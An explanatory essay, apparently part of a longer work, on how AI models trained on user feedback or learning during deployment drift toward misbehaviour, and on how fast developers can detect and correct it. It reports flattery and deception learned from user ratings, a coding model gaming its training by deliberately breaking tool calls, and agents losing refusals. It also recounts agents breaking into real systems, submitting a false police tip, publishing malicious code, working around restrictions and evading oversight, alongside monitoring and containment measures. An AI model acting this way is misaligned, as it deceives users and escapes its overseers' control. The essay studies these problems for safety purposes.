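In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that caused the model to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

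OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release of the GPT‑4o update. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on the favourable results. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

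OpenAI could make this correction quickly because it still had the old model and fully controlled which one people used. But training on more ratings of the same kind would probably have made the flattery worse. People at the company had to look at the model's behavior and decide that the ratings were misleading. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

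Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied repeated training of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, they collected conversations that these users had rated especially well or badly and trained the model on the ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

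In one task, the chatbot's booking tool failed when it tried to book a ticket. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed themselves and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which changed what users did and therefore the feedback that trained it.

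The model also learned which users to manipulate. When only 2% of users in a therapy-like task would reward harmful encouragement, it identified them from cues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change, and the model trained with this 2% scored no worse on them than the original model.

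The remedies worked less well than Williams and colleagues expected. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the model's harmful behaviour didn't fall much, though its scores on safety benchmarks improved. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it talked people out of booking instead.

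Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, and Williams and colleagues call the setup of the smoking task unrealistic. They trained on conversations of only one or two turns because their method became unstable with longer ones. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to misbehave. The experiments are good evidence that training on ratings can select for manipulation when some users reward it, but they don't measure how many real users would.

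Evidence from a commercial product is more encouraging. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on programmers' responses. The company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing that it hasn't got worse. In one comparison, programmers kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor had earlier used the method on its code-suggestion tool, which then made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

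Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. Its trainers discarded any example in which it used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure out of its training data. Later, it put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

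Jackson and colleagues think cheating is more likely in live training than in simulations but harder to get away with, because real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each trick leads to a bug report. That is plausible for programming, where users can run the code and restore an earlier version. User complaints would have worked less well as a check in the booking task, since users who couldn't see the failed booking wouldn't have known to complain until later.

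### Agents that become less safe as they learn

Notes like those that misled Liang and colleagues' agents can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent complete three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down strategies from its experience. With these notes, the agent's refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

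Notes about feedback can lead to reward hacking too. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave models records of past actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback on each. One customer service agent offered refunds to people who hadn't asked, because refunds had gone with good ratings in the past. A medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because that had worked for earlier patients. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had scored well before over what the user or the business needed. The researchers wrote most of these records by hand, so the rates don't show how often agents would create such records themselves. They saw similar results when the agents built up their own memories through simulated conversations.

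Self-training can have the same effect on weights. Shao and colleagues studied small models that set themselves programming problems and learned from solving them. Over 200 training steps, the models gradually became less likely to respond safely to harmful requests. The programming tasks didn't require this change, but they never tested how the models responded to such requests, so training didn't preserve the safe behaviour.

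Removing harmful tasks wouldn't be enough to prevent the problem. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe in high-stakes situations even when all their experience came from harmless tasks and their weights stayed the same. The study attributes this to experience that mostly records how to complete tasks. An agent with only that kind of experience has no examples of when to refuse a task.

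*SEABench* (2026) compares an agent that updates itself with a matched copy that doesn't, which separates changes in the agent from changes in its tasks. In one case, the updated agent disclosed access information that nobody needed, while its copy kept it private. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that feedback moved initially aligned models towards misaligned behaviour when breaking the rules repeatedly brought higher rewards, and that existing alignment training based on reinforcement learning gave only limited protection.

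### What happens to tests made before release

Developers now usually train a model, fix its weights, test it and release it, so the test results apply to the weights that people use. If those weights change during use, the results gradually go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from its users.

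Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them also have good reasons, so an update that rewards user satisfaction teaches it to refuse less often. After six months it has abilities that the tests didn't find and complies with requests it used to refuse, although nobody attacked it. The initiative thought in January 2026 that leading models were still a long way from learning like this. Cursor's method is partly similar, since it learns from live use but tests each new version before releasing it.

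Testing more often would help, but it would be expensive. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the researcher Stephanie Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Alignment training is also too large and expensive for developers to repeat after every small update. Chan also warns that a model may learn to pass frequent tests without becoming safer, especially if the results feed back into its training.

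Some methods don't depend on testing a fixed model. Chan suggests programs that check a model's outputs or internal activity while it is in use. Another option is to test whether certain relations hold even when the right answers change. For example, a self-driving car should drive differently if traffic laws change, but it should still obey the law in the same way by day and by night. Chan thinks such methods are probably not enough on their own.

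The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting how far a model can drift from the version that passed its tests, and testing it again if it drifts further. This would catch large changes, but only if the limit measures the right thing. The agent in the long corridor changed its choice at each step only slightly and still ended up far from where it used to go, so a limit on the change at each step could miss such a shift. A tight limit would also prevent some of the learning that made continued training attractive. The initiative's other proposals include keeping detailed records of what a model learned and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe. It describes none of them as fully developed.

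*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Terry et al., 2026) describes the change as the loss of a "last-mover advantage". Safety training now comes near the end of a model's development, so it can correct what earlier training got wrong. With continual learning, the last influence on a model would be its job. People whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about their time, and a model rewarded for similar work might change in similar ways. Terry and colleagues add that months of connected memories could affect a model's behavior, and testers would struggle to reproduce them.

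Terry and colleagues also see benefits in continued training. If a model responds badly to a new situation, its developers could quickly retrain it to handle similar ones. That fix might last longer than adding another line to its instructions. A model that remembers what it did could explain its actions more accurately, provided it was honest. If it stored its memories in ordinary language, people or monitoring programs could read what it had learned. But they caution that methods that teach new skills well may not correct values as well.

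Terry and colleagues consider the risks of updating a deployed model much greater when it can drift without limit and people can't read what has changed. Developers can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights. Terry and colleagues expect companies to prefer readable, limited updates for products they sell to the public, unless rivals gain a large advantage from unreadable, unlimited ones. Readable memories still carry a risk, because an agent that differs from the standard model only in a few text files can reproduce itself by copying those files, without stealing any weights.

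## Whether correction can keep pace with AI agents

Genes take thousands of years to spread, so natural selection fell far behind the world that people built. Developers can retrain a model in weeks, but agents also act fast, and correction can still lag if their actions create new situations faster than developers can correct the model.

### Pope's case against the comparison

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human behavior diverged from what selection favored for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Genes set up the brain's reward circuitry and its rules for learning, but people get their knowledge from experience. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while selection makes one per generation.

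In most animals, nearly everything those updates achieved disappears at death. Human culture let each generation teach the next. If people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes:

$$\frac{1.2\times10^{9}}{10^{4}} \approx 10^{5}$$

On this account, human abilities took off because a huge amount of learning had been going to waste until culture began to preserve it. AI training has no comparable waste to recover. Gradient descent directly adjusts all of a model's weights, including those that hold its knowledge, and developers keep the result. Pope argues that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build a learner whose own training signal did not reflect what they wanted, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that designed it, and let it run without supervision.

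Pope also denies that human drives are an example of values failing after training. A person born today learns in the modern world from the start, so foragers and city dwellers are separate training runs of a similar brain. This objection is good for learned behaviour but weaker for the taste for sweetness, which is inborn.

### The replies

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, answers that the gap between the inner and outer processes doesn't have to be a billionfold. The inner process only has to be effective enough that the outer one can't keep it in check. Selection has always acted on culture, but it was more effective when culture changed slowly. Monastic forms of Christianity, for example, were limited in size because they produced few descendants. Now that culture changes quickly compared with a human lifetime,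 far more people live in cultures whose members have few children.

In the model of laying dates, a shift of half a day per generation was enough to keep the birds permanently late, which supports Mowshowitz on this point.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, and instead compares developers with an imaginary designer, Ev. But Byrnes thinks Pope explains only how people pass ideas on, not how they select and build on them. Language models already absorb ideas on a vast scale, so the larger change would come when they can also select and build on ideas by themselves. This change wouldn't be a single jump, and Byrnes expects that Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years.

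Pope thinks AI could advance very quickly by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data. To assess the first route, Pope compared eight alignment methods with eleven recent technical advances and expected no method to clash disastrously with any advance. Pope worries more about the second, because repeated rounds of data gathering could move a system away from human values. Mowshowitz thinks both routes closely resemble culture, since people also work out better ways to teach one another. If many copies of an AI could do a researcher's job at machine speed, progress might become orders of magnitude faster. Pope replied that fast progress alone isn't a sharp left turn, which also requires earlier alignment to break.

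They also disagree about whether the human case is evidence at all. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued fitness, everyone would find that reassuring, so the actual history should worry us. Pope answers that an observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true. If wasted learning made the human jump nearly certain anyway, the jump is not evidence of how optimisers in general behave.

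Pope makes a strong case against predicting a sudden leap in AI abilities from the human one. The case is weaker against the possibility that correction will lag behind agents, because a lag doesn't require a stored-up advantage. Agents have also changed since Pope wrote. Anthropic reports that in the cybersecurity tests where Claude broke into real systems, each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An agent can work out a great deal in that time before any update to its weights, and if it keeps notes, some of that knowledge will reach later runs, much as culture passes knowledge between people on a larger scale.

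Developers still have two advantages over natural selection. They can train on what an agent did and wrote during a run, whereas selection acts only on how many offspring an animal leaves. Each run also starts from a model that contains a lot of information about human values. How much these advantages help depends on how quickly developers notice that something has gone wrong.

### The four stages of correction

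To correct a deployed model, people have to notice the failure, diagnose it, retrain the model and release the new version. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long each stage takes.

People can take months to notice an AI agent's error. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up murder tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered it after 72 days, on 28 September, and told the police after 81 days, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. They hadn't noticed the tip either, because it had gone to spam.

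The break-ins took longer to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of three to April. The company found them on 24 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

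A fault in monitoring can hide a problem for even longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of suspicious conversations. The model didn't cause this gap, but missing records would also hide a model's failures.

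People notice failures much sooner when the failures annoy users. OpenAI saw within days that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. When technical faults made Claude's answers worse in August 2025, Anthropic's internal checks missed the problem, but developers were complaining widely by the end of the month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. By contrast, nobody was waiting for the result of the police tip, and the two hacked organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions.

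Automated monitoring could shorten this stage most. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system that reads each agent's session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people. Anthropic has since built monitors that block an action before it happens, and in its tests they reliably caught the behaviour seen in the break-ins. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as a simulation.

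Diagnosis can be slow even when developers have every transcript. On 30 July, Anthropic thought the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement. It now thought the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and biased towards explanations that let them continue, but it found no single root cause. Anthropic's explanation of Claude's blackmail in tests also came late. Researchers reported the behaviour in 2025, and the explanation came in 2026 (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

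Retraining is sometimes quick. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the company noticed a model gaming its rewards during training and resumed from a version three days older. But by spring it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, even though AI can help people with the checking. It froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. After the July discoveries it paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

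OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident looks faster. OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight* gives Astra's release date as 3 September, 44 days after the disclosure. But OpenAI may have started work on the improvement before the disclosure, and a perfect score on one test doesn't rule out the same fault elsewhere. Anthropic's newer models improved less. In a simulated version of Anthropic's worst incident, they took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for the original model.

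Deploying a corrected model is usually the quickest stage of correction if the developer hosts it. Cursor can do it in five hours. Developers can withdraw a model just as fast. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use by Foreign Nationals* reports that Anthropic cut off all customers from two models on 12 June 2026, after a government order. Natural selection has no equivalent way to suspend a trait, such as the human taste for sugar, until a better one evolves.

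### How much an agent does in the meantime

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, against about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that speed, one agent working without a break would finish 36 tasks a day. Measured in such tasks, the delays look like this:

| Case | Delay | 40-minute tasks in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's fastest update | 5 hours | 7.5 |
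| GPT-4o's flattery, from release to full restoration of the old version | About 5 days | 180 |
| Hugging Face incident, from disclosure to GPT-6 Astra | 44 days | About 1,600 |
| False police tip, from submission to discovery | 72 days | About 2,600 |
| January break-in, from incident to discovery | 6 to 8 months | About 6,600 to 8,700 |

The ratio of correction time to task time therefore runs from under ten to several thousand for a single agent. If m copies run at once and each task takes τ, the number of tasks they finish under the faulty policy is

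$$N = \frac{m\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}})}{\tau}$$

where the two times are how long developers take to notice the fault and then to withdraw the model. If they leave it running while they look for a cure, the time for diagnosis, retraining and redeployment replaces the time to stop it. With 1,000 copies, the delay in the police case would cover about 2.6 million tasks.

These figures are rough. The delays involve different models and different stages, and few of the tasks would expose a fault. The incidents aren't a random sample, either. Companies are more likely to publicise serious failures, and failures that nobody has found yet are missing, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. The number of tasks is also a poor measure of harm. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for only about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

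The laying-date model of selection gave a correction time of about 570 years for people. If people invented a new kind of food every five years, they would meet 114 of them in that time. Discovering the police tip took less than a two-thousandth as long, but an agent could have finished thousands of tasks before the discovery. Most of those tasks would change nothing important, so the number of tasks isn't equivalent to the number of new foods. But the comparison shows that faster training isn't enough to prevent a lag if the learner has become faster too.

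The same delay in noticing a fault is also worse when agents are faster, because they complete more tasks before anyone notices. Cutting the time per task from 75 minutes to 40 nearly doubles that number. Developers can offset this by noticing faults sooner or by slowing the agents down.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can give a new model to a few partners before releasing it to the public. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks, and the developer needs ten days to withdraw the model after the first case. In those ten days, the developer can expect 0.2 further cases if partners run 2,000 tasks a day, or about 200 if the public runs two million a day.

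But a small trial also reveals less. The partners would encounter the fault once every 50 days on average, so a two-month trial would miss it about 30% of the time. The public would encounter it about 20 times on the first day. Staged release works best when each stage lasts long enough to reveal faults that would be intolerable in the next stage.

Smaller steps in capability help for a similar reason, provided developers finish correcting one model before they release the next. They don't always manage this; Anthropic was already testing Mythos 5.1 when it published its assessment of Mythos 5 in September. Better behaviour can also lead people to give a model more freedom. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but said people were using it more autonomously than any earlier model and that it was better at working around restrictions.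 *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that it worked around restrictions in less than one in 10,000 completions, which could still mean hundreds of cases in ten million completions.

Slowing down to correct problems delays other work. To strengthen its security in 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. OpenAI withdrew an internal model that worked on long tasks so the company could test it further, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026) quotes an employee who said this slowed OpenAI's own work. Competition discourages such delays. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra at launch as better than every rival, while conceding that the model still sometimes tried to evade human oversight.

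Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, slowing other releases and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping. Anthropic supports a verifiable industry-wide agreement on pace, which would reduce the penalty for any one company that slows down. It says such an agreement would require companies and governments to coordinate.

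### Limiting lasting changes

Developers can also let an agent work quickly while restricting its lasting effects. It might draft an email but not send it, or edit a copy of a database and wait for a person to approve the changes. The occupancy penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tested instead limit which states a policy visits. Restricting lasting effects helps even if nobody yet knows what is wrong with the agent, because people have time to notice a fault before its effects spread.

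PyPI, the public library that hosted the malicious package, removed it automatically after about an hour. If the library had held new packages for a day before releasing them, its scanners might have caught this one before any of the 15 systems ran it. Anthropic now blocks outgoing connections from its computing clusters by default. It also asks partners who test its less restricted models to keep those models in a sealed environment, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the tests begin.

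Such limits are hard to set by listing forbidden actions. Haiku could send its false tip because the list in its instructions did not include submitting ordinary forms. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* reports that after discovering the tip, Anthropic ended the testing process responsible and added a validation step. A rule that blocks every lasting change unless someone has allowed it would leave fewer gaps.

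Customers pay for agents to make lasting changes, such as publishing code and completing orders. If a person has to approve each change, the agent can work no faster than that person, which would remove much of its value. Companies will therefore be tempted to approve whole categories of action in advance. They will probably start with the most frequent actions, which are not always the easiest to reverse.

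### Agents that stop or ask for help

A more selective approach is to slow an agent down only when it doesn't know what to do. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Plaut, argues that some situations are ambiguous no matter what a system has learned. If a coffee-making robot never saw a vase during training, it can't tell from experience whether breaking one is bad. People are too few and too slow to resolve this by checking every action, so Plaut wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives.

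Plaut and collaborators tested ways for an agent to decide when to ask for help in CoinRun, the game whose agent ran past the coin. The agent could hand control to a skilled mentor for the rest of a level, and the aim was a high score with few requests. One of the two best methods asked for help when the agent gave no action a high probability. The other asked with a fixed chance at every step, so an agent that had spent a long time on a level was more likely to have asked. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help on randomly chosen levels. Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is too subtle a change for them to detect. The fixed-chance method also benefited because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and it would be a poor way to decide when to ask if the agent's first mistake could be fatal.

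Language models gave better results. The team told 12 of them that they could quit a task, and had another model rate their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3 on 144 simulated jobs. Instructions that explained when to quit raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Only mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. The experiment doesn't establish that quitting caused the gain, since any reminder about safety might have helped, but it suggests that models can be more cautious with very little loss of helpfulness.

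Plaut's earlier formal guarantees apply only to agents that can ask a mentor. A newer theorem, by Liaw and Plaut, covers agents with nobody to ask. At each step the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, which earns nothing. Let x measure how far a situation is from familiar ones, with 0 as fully familiar, and let r(x) be the expected reward for acting there. If the reward can't change faster than some rate L, then

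$$r(x) \;\geq\; r(0) - L\,\lVert x\rVert$$

With r(0) = 1 and L = 0.5, acting is worthwhile out to a distance of at least 2. At a distance of 6, the agent could lose at most 2. It may accept that risk to find out whether its policy works there, if it will meet similar situations often enough to benefit. The more steps it has left, the further it can reasonably explore. Liaw and Plaut prove that such an agent's average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero.

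The theorem assumes that each situation is drawn independently of the others. This excludes agent-induced shift, where an agent's earlier actions affect the situations it later faces, as when it cuts down the trees and then finds itself on bare ground. The theorem also assumes the agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which real agents may systematically misjudge. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be a real and unacceptable attack if it were on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because its systems showed the year as 2026. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but in most reruns from parts of the same transcript it kept attacking.

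An agent also needs a way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, reports that Anthropic classed most of the unintended actions it disclosed in October as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Training can encourage this behavior if it rewards only finished tasks, because an agent that stops to ask will score worse than one that works around the restriction.

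Answering agents' requests for help also takes people. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each taking 1,000 steps a day and asking for help on 1% of them. At two minutes per request, answering all 100,000 daily requests would take more than 400 people working eight hours a day. The company could save money by having its agents ask less often, and customers might prefer agents that rarely interrupt them. Plaut argues that nobody should use agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to lead people to do so anyway. For that reason, the research also covers agents that have to be cautious on their own.
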